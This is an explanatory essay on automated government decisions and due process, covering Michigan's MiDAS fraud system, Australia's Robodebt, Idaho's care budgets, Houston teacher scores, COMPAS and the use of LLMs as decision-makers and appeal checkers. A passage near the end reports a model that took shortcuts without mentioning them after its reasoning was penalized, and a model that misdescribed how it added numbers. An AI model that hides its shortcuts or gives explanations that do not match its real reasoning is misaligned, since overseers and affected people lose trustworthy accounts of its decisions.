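A caseworker who overlooks an exception harms only the people on their own list, but a computer program that omits the exception harms everyone it should have protected, in every office, until somebody changes the program. The program's errors are correlated, meaning they occur together because they share a cause. Each wrong decision looks like an ordinary mistake, so an appeal judge who reads one file cannot tell that thousands of others contain the same error.

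### The same average, a different risk

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year and expects to get 5% of them wrong, or 5,000. If the errors are independent of one another, the total will barely change from year to year. The standard deviation, which measures how far a result typically falls from the average, is

$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)} = \sqrt{100{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 69$$

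where $n$ is the number of cases and $p$ is the chance of an error in each. In 95 years out of 100, the total would fall between about 4,860 and 5,140.

Now suppose one system decides every case, with a 5% chance of a fault that makes all its decisions wrong. The expected number of errors is still 5,000, but either nobody gets a wrong decision or all 100,000 people do.

Human errors are also correlated, since a harsh asylum judge is harsh in case after case. The middle row of the table overstates this correlation by treating each official as either always right or always wrong.

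| Who decides the 100,000 cases | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 10,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers whose errors are independent | 5,000 | 69 | Practically none |
| 100 officials, each with a 5% chance of getting all of their 1,000 cases wrong | 5,000 | 2,180 | About 1% |
| One system with a 5% chance of getting every case wrong | 5,000 | 21,800 | 5% |

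The residual-error formula gives the same result for these rows because it uses only averages, but the difference matters to an appeals office. An office with enough staff to correct 5,000 mistakes a year will cope easily in the first row, but 100,000 mistakes at once would overwhelm it.

Using one system also removes a way to notice errors. Researchers discovered how much asylum judges differ by comparing judges in the same court. When one system decides every case, researchers have no second judge to compare it with, and people may mistake its repeated errors for consistency.

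Most real faults affect only some cases, like the Arkansas coding mistake about diabetes and cerebral palsy. But the same reasoning applies to the people in the affected group, who will all get the wrong decision.

### How Michigan automated fraud findings

On October 1, 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The system looked for people who might have claimed unemployment benefits dishonestly, decided whether they had committed fraud, and collected the money. A contractor had recommended automation partly because the agency's staff were reluctant to find fraud, which they saw as too harsh on claimants. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the process in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*:

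1. MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If someone had received both in the same quarter, it flagged possible fraud.
2. If the employer had not listed the wages week by week, MiDAS divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks.
3. It then sent the person a questionnaire, either by mail or through an online account. People who had chosen the online option got a generic email that did not mention fraud.
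4. Anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by mail, automatically received a finding of intentional fraud.
5. MiDAS sent two notices and a bill for the overpayment, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount and interest of 1% a month.
6. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, the state could take tax refunds and then part of the person's wages.

The second step could make an honest claim look false. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and draws benefits for the other eight. Spreading the wages over 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so the person appears to have hidden $500 in wages in each of the eight weeks without work.

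Answering the questionnaire did not necessarily help. The first question was whether the person had intentionally given false information, and the second was why the person had felt entitled to benefits. Someone who answered no to the first but chose "I needed the money" for the second still received a fraud finding, as did anyone who answered that someone else had filed the claim. Michigan law defines fraud as intentional, but MiDAS could not determine what a person had intended.

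Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so it often wrote to people who no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their accounts. It also kept mailing letters to addresses after earlier letters there had been returned. The first of the two notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the person had lied. The second had the same title and form number but often a different case number, and it did not mention the first.

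One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a bill for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. A human examiner, rather than the automated system, had opened the fraud case after her former employer objected to her claim. The questionnaire was in her online account, which someone checked 22 times before the agency found fraud, but she said she had not known about the questionnaire.

The agency turned off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, four months after a group of claimants sued. That November, the US Department of Labor reported that Michigan had broken federal law. Among other things, the state had found people guilty of intentional fraud without staff assessing their intent, and had sometimes calculated overpayments from estimated wages.

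### What the review found

In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and it reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

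Together these come to about 70%. The 93% figure often given in news reports, such as Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the early results led Congressman Sander Levin to call for a review of the rest.

In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS was right that the person had been overpaid but wrong to find fraud, because the person had not meant to defraud anyone. The penalty resulted from the fraud finding.

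The table's error rate is about half as high for cases with a human investigator, but the investigators worked on different cases, so the two rates are not a fair comparison. Staff who decided cases also followed the same preset rules as the program. About halfway through reviewing the cases with staff involvement, the agency had reversed 6,872 findings. It attributed 72% of these to averaging wages over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). This one assumption led to nearly 5,000 unsound findings, which the staff working on the cases did not prevent. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do, so some of the people it cleared may have committed fraud.

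It is also unclear how many cases a computer decided alone. The 2017 count was 64% of the cases reviewed, but the agency had estimated in the earlier lawsuit that only 14.8% of the findings might have been fully automatic. The two figures are presumably based on different definitions, since a person could carry out almost any stage of the process.

Few people appealed. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud findings, about 7% of the total, so an agency that relied on them to judge the system would have missed almost all of the problem. According to Government Technology, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also pointed to a major data-import glitch that often led MiDAS to issue fraud accusations without all the information it needed.

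### The *Bauserman* lawsuit

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He appealed online and on time, and the agency passed his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. Three months later it read what he had submitted, found that he had been eligible all along, declared its earlier decisions "null and void," and returned his money. Teddy Broe, another claimant, missed the deadline because the notices went to an online account he no longer used. The agency at first rejected his appeal as late, but he too eventually won and received a refund.

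Both men sued for damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for money when it violates their right to due process under Michigan's constitution, unless another adequate remedy exists. The majority reasoned that a right without a remedy is only a hope or a wish. The dissenters thought creating such a remedy was the legislature's job. The court did not decide what had happened to the two men, because at that stage it had to assume their allegations were true.

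Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covered only people who had lost money without a chance to be heard. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) puts the number wrongly accused at about 40,000. Of the 9,989 people who contacted the lawyers through a website, just over 3,000 qualified, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*.

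Cahoo and others brought a separate federal case and asked to represent a group of about 67,000 people. In 2020 the judge refused because its members had not all had the same problems with MiDAS. He thought that people whom the agency had found guilty only because they had not replied might have made a suitable group. But the plaintiffs in that position could not represent it, in part because they had not listed the lawsuit when they filed for bankruptcy.

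A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that using a computer to cut off benefits does not change what due process requires. But by 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that each had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court held that two supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly condemned such a procedure. It did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. So even when one program makes all the decisions, courts may require people to prove their claims separately.

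### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on a similar shortcut. Tax office records showed people's annual income, but their welfare payments depended on their fortnightly income. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

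Staff used to investigate such mismatches before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, the government asked people to explain the difference themselves, often with payslips that were years old. If they could not, it calculated the debt from their annual average, which cannot show what a person with irregular work earned in a particular fortnight. The scheme reversed the burden of proof, since someone who claims a debt normally has to prove that it exists.

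In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income like this did not comply with the law.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. Some went without food, and some died by suicide. An earlier class action settlement of A$112 million did not take account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered. On June 23, 2026, a federal judge approved a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation for about 125,000 people, an average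 of A$3,800 each. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

The money was due to reach people before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September, Parliament passed a bill to protect the payments from tax and income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that financed the lawsuit has gone to the appeals court over its own payout, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

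### Simple rules and missing procedure

One scheme divided by 13 and the other by 26, correctly every time, with none of the "wildly unpredictable behavior" that Rane attributes to AI. A clerk with a calculator would have reached the same results. The harm came from the number of cases and the lack of safeguards that would have caught the mistake, such as a clear notice, a duty to prove the debt, or an official who asked what the person had actually earned.

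A readable model would not have been enough either. Both rules were far simpler than the regressions and decision trees Rane would accept, but people could not use that simplicity to defend themselves because nobody clearly explained the calculation to them.

Automation removed one safeguard that no statute mentions, which is that staff sometimes hesitate to accuse people. The Michigan contractor treated this reluctance as a defect in the agency's culture, but so many of the accusations failed on review that the staff had good reason to hesitate.

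### How programmers change the law

No legislature decided that wages earned in five weeks should be treated as if they were earned over thirteen. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Keats Citron, explains how such a rule can take effect without anyone openly adopting it.

American law treats general rules and individual decisions differently. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that landowners were entitled to a hearing before Denver charged them a special tax based on facts about their own properties. Seven years later it held that nobody was entitled to a hearing on an across-the-board increase, because hearing everyone would be impractical. People affected by a general rule have other protections. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it.

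Both kinds of protection can fail when an agency uses a computer program. Citron argues that programmers routinely change the law's meaning when they translate it into code. They may not know the policy well, and programming languages handle yes-or-no questions better than matters of judgment. For example, federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions, some of which referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to write only the three-month limit. The program would apply a new and harsher rule to everyone, but the agency would not have published it for comment, and each person affected would receive what looked like an individual decision.

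Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied Medicaid to people with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that did not exist in law. Another denied it to pregnant women. Others gave benefits to people who did not qualify, such as food stamps for students who did not work the required 20 hours a week. In all, the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

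Citron also thinks the *Mathews* test is poorly suited to such faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that $2,000 in benefits is at stake in a hearing and an expert would charge $50,000 to examine the program. A court that considers only this case will refuse to require the examination. But if the same fault affects 10,000 people, $20 million is at stake, and the examination is well worth $50,000.

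The problem may lie more in how courts apply the test than in the test itself. In *Mathews*, the Court considered the cost of giving every disability claimant a hearing, so a court could also consider how examining the program once would benefit everyone. But the court would need some evidence that the fault was widespread, and a person with a single letter from the agency is unlikely to have any.

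### A second model as the appeal body

An agency might try to guard against a fault in one LLM by having another LLM decide the appeals. Whether this works depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

If the second model's decision is final and every losing party appeals, the overall error rate will be that of the second model. If that model is only as accurate as the first, it will reverse as many right decisions as wrong ones. It is more useful for identifying cases for a person to examine, because when the two models disagree, at least one must be wrong.

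Suppose two models are each right in 90% of cases. If their errors are independent, the second will disagree with nine of every ten errors the first makes. If their errors overlap as much as those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did on hard federal appeals (kappa of about 0.58), the second will disagree with only about four of every ten. In the other six or so, both models will give the same wrong answer, and their agreement will make it appear correct.

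Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's actual results are less encouraging because their questions were so difficult. GPT-4o differed from the court in about 46 of every 100 answers, and the models' rates of agreement imply that Claude 3.5 gave the same answer as GPT-4o in 36 of those 46. Sending a person only the cases where the two models disagreed would therefore have exposed about ten of the 46. Similar training may explain the overlap, and so may the summaries that both models read.

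The models overlapped much less in which questions they answered inconsistently. Across the questions, the correlation between any two models' consistency was only 0.12 to 0.18. All three gave inconsistent answers on just 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A second model may therefore be a reasonable check on answers the first reached partly by chance, but a poor one on tendencies both models share.

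These three models are old, but newer ones also fail on some of the same cases. All nine models in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* were wrong more than 75% of the time on cases under an old statute, so any two of them were both wrong on more than half of those cases. But a model from another company can sometimes help, as GPT-5.4 did when two Claude models confused the same exemptions.

An agency that wants a second model should therefore measure how often the two models err together on its own kind of case, since models from different companies may still make the same errors. It should also give the second model the original file, because a model that reads only the first model's summary will miss any fact the summary leaves out, however good the second model is.

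### Correcting everyone's case at once

Once someone finds a fault in a central system, an agency can correct it everywhere at once, whereas people have to challenge a biased official's decisions one by one. Coglianese and Lai similarly suggest that fixing an algorithm may be easier than retraining many people.

Michigan's experience partly supports this. The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in every office by turning off part of the program. It also had a record of every case, so it could review findings against people who had never appealed. Its reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply, because they all had the same defect. Nobody has done anything similar for the people who lost their asylum cases before the harshest judges. Warren McCleskey presented a statistical study but still had to prove discrimination in his own case.

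The advantage begins only when someone finds the fault and is willing to fix it. MiDAS produced about 3,000 fraud findings a month, so each month of delay exposed thousands more people to the same error. In Colorado, programmers left incorrect rules in place for long periods despite heavy pressure to fix them, and caseworkers entered false data to get the right answer from the system. In Australia, the warning came before the scheme started. A biased official may also go uncorrected for years, but will decide far fewer cases in that time.

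Changing a program also stops a central fault quickly but corrects only future decisions, and repairing past ones can take much longer. Michigan took two years to review its past cases, and the *Bauserman* settlement received final approval more than eight years after the lawsuit began. Checking many of the findings based on averaged wages required employers' records for each person.

The argument is also weaker for LLMs than for programs like MiDAS. An engineer can find and delete the line of code that divides wages by 13, and predict the effect. An LLM has no such line, and new instructions or further training may fix one kind of mistake but also change the outcome in cases that were decided correctly. This is one reason Caputo would require a new public process whenever an update amounts to changing the rule.

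## Notice and reasons

The letters that MiDAS sent in Michigan explained why the state thought it had overpaid someone, but not why it thought the person had lied. Recipients knew how much they owed, but the accusation was too vague to answer. Due process requires reasons so that a person can find any error and show it to somebody who can correct it.

A mother who loses Medicaid because she "earns too much" cannot check that reason unless she is told the income figure and the limit. In *Ortiz v. Eichler* (1986), a case about welfare notices in Delaware, a federal appeals court upheld an order that required both. According to *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, Delaware had to explain each decision individually, in terms the claimant could understand, and show any calculation of income. Even a detailed explanation is inadequate, however,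 if the details it gives are not what produced the decision.

### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Each year it gives each participant a budget that caps their services. Some budgets suddenly dropped by more than 30%. Matthew S., who relied on developmental therapy, went from $52,000 to $34,000, according to *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023). Christie Mathwig, who could not take her medication or evacuate in an emergency without help, lost 21%. The state gave neither of them a reason. Eppink, who became their lawyer, wrote to ask how the state had calculated the budgets, and its attorneys replied that the system was a "trade secret."

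The lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in 2012, and within weeks a federal court ordered the state to disclose the system. It was a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet with the formulas in hidden cells.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how it worked. An assessor visited each person and filled in a six-page form about their needs, such as how much help they needed with eating or using the toilet. The spreadsheet started from a fixed amount and added or subtracted dollars for particular answers:

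$$B = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j$$

Here $B$ is the budget, $b_0$ is the fixed amount, $x_j$ is an answer on the form, and $b_j$ is the dollar amount for that answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., the spreadsheet started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

A budget can therefore fall because the person's answers changed or because the state changed the dollar amounts. People need to know which, because the assessor's visit notes may disprove a wrong answer but won't help them challenge a bad formula. Officials acknowledged that the plaintiffs' budgets fell after the state reran its statistics and revised the formulas, but none could say why the new formulas cut some people's budgets so severely. According to Eppink, each witness named a colleague who might know, until the lawyers were referred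 back to someone they had already asked.

The data behind the formulas were poor. The state started with records for 3,512 people and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest were incomplete, matched nobody in the state's systems, or were unbelievable, including one that gave a person's budget as $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. The state argued that this was still a large enough sample, but the judge, Lynn Winmill, answered that so many known errors suggested unknown ones too.

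The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too small a budget. In an earlier period, when people could have a human reconsider their budget, 62% of the reconsidered budgets went up, though those cases were probably not typical. The state pointed out that the average person spent less than their budget. Winmill replied that "averages do not negate specifics" and held that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process. He ordered the state to improve the tool and test it regularly, but did not require it to be perfect.

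Winmill also rejected three versions of the notice. The first did not explain the cuts. The second had a section called "Why Your Budget Has Changed," which attributed the new budget to a combination of changes in the person's needs, a behavior assessment, the budget tool and Idaho law. It did not identify which of these had affected that person. The state attached the answers from both years so that people could compare them, but not every answer affected the budget. Someone who found five changed answers could not tell which had reduced it. Winmill held that the state had to give its reasons rather than leave people to work them out.

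The third notice came closer. It had a box for the assessor to tick if they had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. A tick was a sufficient reason if the assessor had watched the person get dressed. But if the assessor had relied on someone else's comment, the person could not tell that from the tick and would not know what to dispute. Winmill suggested a separate box with room for an explanation. The software did not cause this flaw. Even when everyone can follow a formula, people still need to know where its inputs came from.

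The state also restricted access to the booklet that assessors used to score people's abilities and behavior. People could look at it but not copy it, and the state kept it out of appeal hearings because the publisher feared losing sales. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and nobody could prove a scoring mistake without the booklet. Winmill weighed the *Mathews* factors and ruled for the plaintiffs, adding that the state could protect the publisher by disclosing only the pages people needed, under a court order that limited how those pages were used.

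The Idaho Medicaid case shows how much money and work it can take to obtain an explanation. The plaintiffs' lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and worked over 2,000 hours to reach a settlement. The state then chose another assessment with a secret manual, although the publisher sold the manual online for $130. In 2023 the court said that hiding it "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process," according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reported that 20 other states and the District of Columbia used the same assessment. Idaho had promised a new budget system by 2020, but in September 2025 it was still holding meetings about how to choose an assessment.

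### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by a score from the software company SAS. The score compared the growth in a teacher's students' test results with the state average. SAS divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five ratings. A teacher at −2.01 was rated "well below" average and one at −1.99 only "below," although an expert witness saw no meaningful difference between them. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

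Under earlier cases, a public school teacher facing dismissal must be told the cause in enough detail to show any error. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains why Houston's teachers could not show errors in their performance scores. SAS, the company that calculated the scores, kept its method secret even from the school district, which did not check them. The teachers' expert had much more access to the computer code than any teacher would, and still could not reproduce the scores.

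The district admitted that mistakes could happen, but it would not promptly correct an individual teacher's score. It would have had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, and the new run might change other teachers' scores. So a teacher who wanted to verify her score needed data about every other teacher's students as well as her own.

The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on a case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples had since been destroyed. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but an appeals court held that due process entitled them to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers had a stronger argument, because experts still disputed whether the scores measured good teaching. If the district could not use the scores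 fairly while SAS kept its methods secret, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact."

Smith let the teachers' procedural claim go to trial but dismissed their other claims, including that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching. The Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools," so a district may use a mediocre measure as long as teachers can check whether it has calculated their scores correctly. The parties settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

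### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

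Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge his risk score without knowing how the COMPAS software calculated it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could at least check the information used to calculate it. His COMPAS report listed 21 questions with his answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times, and he could dispute that number if it was wrong. But he could not find out how much each arrest counted, or which other offenders COMPAS had compared him with.

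The court allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports containing a COMPAS score also had to warn judges that:

- the company keeps the weights secret;
- the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet tested it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
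- its makers designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt COMPAS in general, but they do not show whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. If a faulty weight made Loomis's score too high, neither he nor the judge could have found out.

The justices did not understand COMPAS well themselves. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers. They had also refused a brief from the company that made it, though she thought the court "needed all the help it could get." Loomis objected to the use of gender, and the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used it. The court still approved the use of gender, reasoning that it made the predictions more accurate.

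### The dispute over racial bias

The warning about minority offenders came partly from ProPublica's analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to have received a high score. The company disputed this and argued that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

Both statements can be true. As a made-up example, suppose 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of people with a low score do, regardless of race.

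| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 60 | 20 |
| People with a low score | 40 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 56 | 72 |
| Of these, people with a high score | 24 (43%) | 8 (11%) |

A high score indicates the same risk of reoffending in both groups, but a person who would not reoffend is about four times as likely to get one in group A as in the other group. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot indicate the same risk in both groups and also give high scores to the same share of people who would not reoffend. The measured rates also depend on whom the police arrest.

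Disclosing the weights would not settle which kind of equality matters, because people can know exactly how a score works and still disagree about that. Disclosure would help show how much the score depends on race after accounting for age and criminal history, a narrower question that Rudin and colleagues raised when they reconstructed COMPAS.

### Why the cases came out differently

| Case | What the score did | What people could check | Result |
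|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Set the budget | Their answers and, after a court order, the formulas | Notices and tool both violated due process |
| Houston | Could be the ground for dismissal | A general description and a list of their students | Claim survived, then settled |
| Wisconsin | One factor in a sentence | The 21 answers, but not the weights | Allowed with warnings |

Rane treats the Idaho and Wisconsin cases as examples of the same problem. Both cases and the Houston case involved secrecy, so secrecy alone cannot explain why the courts reached different results. The main difference is how much depended on the score. Loomis's judge had other grounds for the sentence and later said it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. Houston also argued that its score was only one factor, but Smith found it unbelievable that a hearing officer would ignore the score the district used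 to decide who was ineffective.

Smith looked at the district's policy and its record of removing teachers. In Wisconsin, the evidence of what had influenced the sentence was mostly the judge's own word, given after Loomis had challenged the sentence. The judge may have been right, but people do not always know what influenced them. The legal setting also mattered, because earlier cases already required that teachers facing dismissal get enough detail to show an error, while judges have wide discretion in sentencing and the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply.

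### Secrecy and complexity

A court can lift secrecy by ordering a government or company to hand over what it has. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) describes a federal judge who ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of its software for analyzing mixed DNA samples. Concerns about the software's accuracy came to light, and the city stopped using it. But a Pennsylvania court refused to let independent scientists review similar software, reasoning that the company could not sell it if it were available for free.

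A court order cannot make a complex system understandable. If a deep neural network had set Idaho's budgets, the judge could have banned it or told the state to use a simpler system, but could not have ordered an explanation that nobody could write.

Idaho's spreadsheet falls in between. Its arithmetic was simple, but it took three experts to work out the reasons for the amounts. A claimant can use the arithmetic to challenge an individual decision, but challenging the amounts usually requires an expert and a group of people to share the cost.

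### A readable notice and a fluent one

Suppose a state cuts a man's home care from 30 hours a week to 23. All of the details are invented. If a readable model made the decision, the notice could simply show the calculation:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting allowance | 10 | 10 |
| Bathing | Needs physical help: +6 | Needs supervision: +3 |
| Walking | Uses a wheelchair: +8 | Uses a wheelchair: +8 |
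| Household | Lives alone: +6 | Lives with an adult: +2 |
| **Hours per week** | **30** | **23** |

The man can see at once that the state has recorded somebody as living with him. The assessor visited during his nephew's two-week stay, but the nephew has since gone home. The man now knows what to prove, and that correcting the entry would restore four hours.

An LLM might write this instead: "We have carefully reviewed your file. You have become more independent in your daily activities, and you now have support at home. We believe that 23 hours a week will allow you to continue living safely." This is easier to read and refers to the same facts. But it does not show how much each fact affected the number of hours, and they may not be why the model chose 23. A doctor's remark that he was "coping well" or the outcomes of similar cases in the agency's records might have lowered the number.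 If he proves that his nephew has left, the model might still answer 23 and write a different explanation.

An explanation is faithful if the stated reason matches what produced the decision. The table is faithful because it is the calculation, but it does not show that four hours is the right amount for living alone. The LLM's paragraph is only more generated text, which can be convincing without describing the network's calculations.

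In a simple example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

Some LLMs write out their reasoning before they decide. This reasoning should be better evidence than an explanation written afterward, because the decision builds on it, but it may leave things out. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning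 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A benefits agency could easily make the same mistake. If it penalized a model for writing that a claimant seemed lazy, the model might stop writing such remarks while the same judgment still affected its decisions. The notices would look fairer, but claimants would have lost their only evidence of that judgment.

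Researchers can also look for the real reasons inside the network, but they cannot yet supply them for each decision. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from trying to explain neural networks fully, which had proved difficult, to safety work with quicker results. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already uses them for some of its monitoring, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. An agency would need even more confidence in such a translation before giving it to someone as the reason they had lost their care.

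An easier check is to change the fact and run the case again. If the agency removes the nephew from the file and the LLM still gives 23 hours, his presence probably was not a reason for the cut. The agency would have to run both versions several times, because an LLM's answer can change by chance. This check can expose some false explanations, but it cannot prove that an explanation is complete, because even if the hours go up, something the explanation left out may also have lowered them.

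### Whether readable models are less accurate

Garrett and Rudin argue that if governments use AI in criminal cases at all, they should use "glass box" AI, which people can fully interpret, and that a government that wants to use anything else should have to justify it with strong evidence. They say that criminal records contain many errors, and that lawyers and judges cannot notice an error if they cannot see how the system used it. They also say that an interpretable model can be more accurate than a black box, though many people believe it must be less accurate.

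Many scholars disagree. Michael Rich, for example, wrote that an interpretable model is necessarily simpler and "thus often less accurate." He has a point in principle, since a model that can combine thousands of details in any way can do everything a short formula does and more. But the extra freedom improves accuracy only if there are more patterns to find. Whether someone commits another crime depends heavily on chance and on events after release, and a complicated model may just learn the mistakes in old records.

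In *Loomis*, Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS. This is good evidence that COMPAS gained little accuracy from being secret, but weaker evidence about modern AI, because COMPAS was not a deep neural network.

The case for readable models is strongest when the relevant facts already fit on a form. An LLM, unlike a short formula, can read a doctor's letter or detect that two reports contradict each other. An agency could have an LLM copy facts from the file onto a form, with page references, and then use a readable formula to calculate the hours. The man could then check both the facts and the arithmetic, though he might still miss something the LLM left out.

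A readable model that makes more errors than a black-box system may still leave fewer uncorrected, because its notices help people find mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a black-box system errs in 6% of cases and people get a tenth of those errors corrected, so 5.4% of cases remain wrong. If a readable model errs in 8% of cases but people get half of those errors corrected, only 4% remain wrong.

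### Human reasons are often rationalizations too

People also give reasons that are not the real ones. None of the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, although it apparently affected their decisions. In a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. If due process required a true account of what caused every decision, human officials could not provide one either.

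The law partly deals with this by holding officials to the reasons they give. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), federal courts have generally judged an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, not on better ones it thought of later. Suppose an official cut the man's hours out of dislike but wrote that his nephew lived with him. The man can still win by proving that the nephew has left. Even an insincere reason is therefore better than none, as long as the decision legally depends on it.

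Courts could apply the same rule to an LLM's explanation. But when a court sends a case back, the agency may decide it again, and an LLM can produce another plausible reason in seconds. Lawyers can at least question an official under oath, although Idaho's officials testified and still could not explain the cuts.

The comparison with people is therefore a good reply to the demand that AI explain its decisions perfectly. It is a much weaker excuse for using an LLM to calculate benefits, because the realistic alternative there is often a formula that shows how the amount was actually calculated, rather than a human official who may hide the real reasons.

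### European rights to an explanation

The EU's GDPR gives people who face automated decisions, including those made by private companies, a right to an explanation. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved." In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The customer asked for this information, but the credit company invoked trade secrecy.

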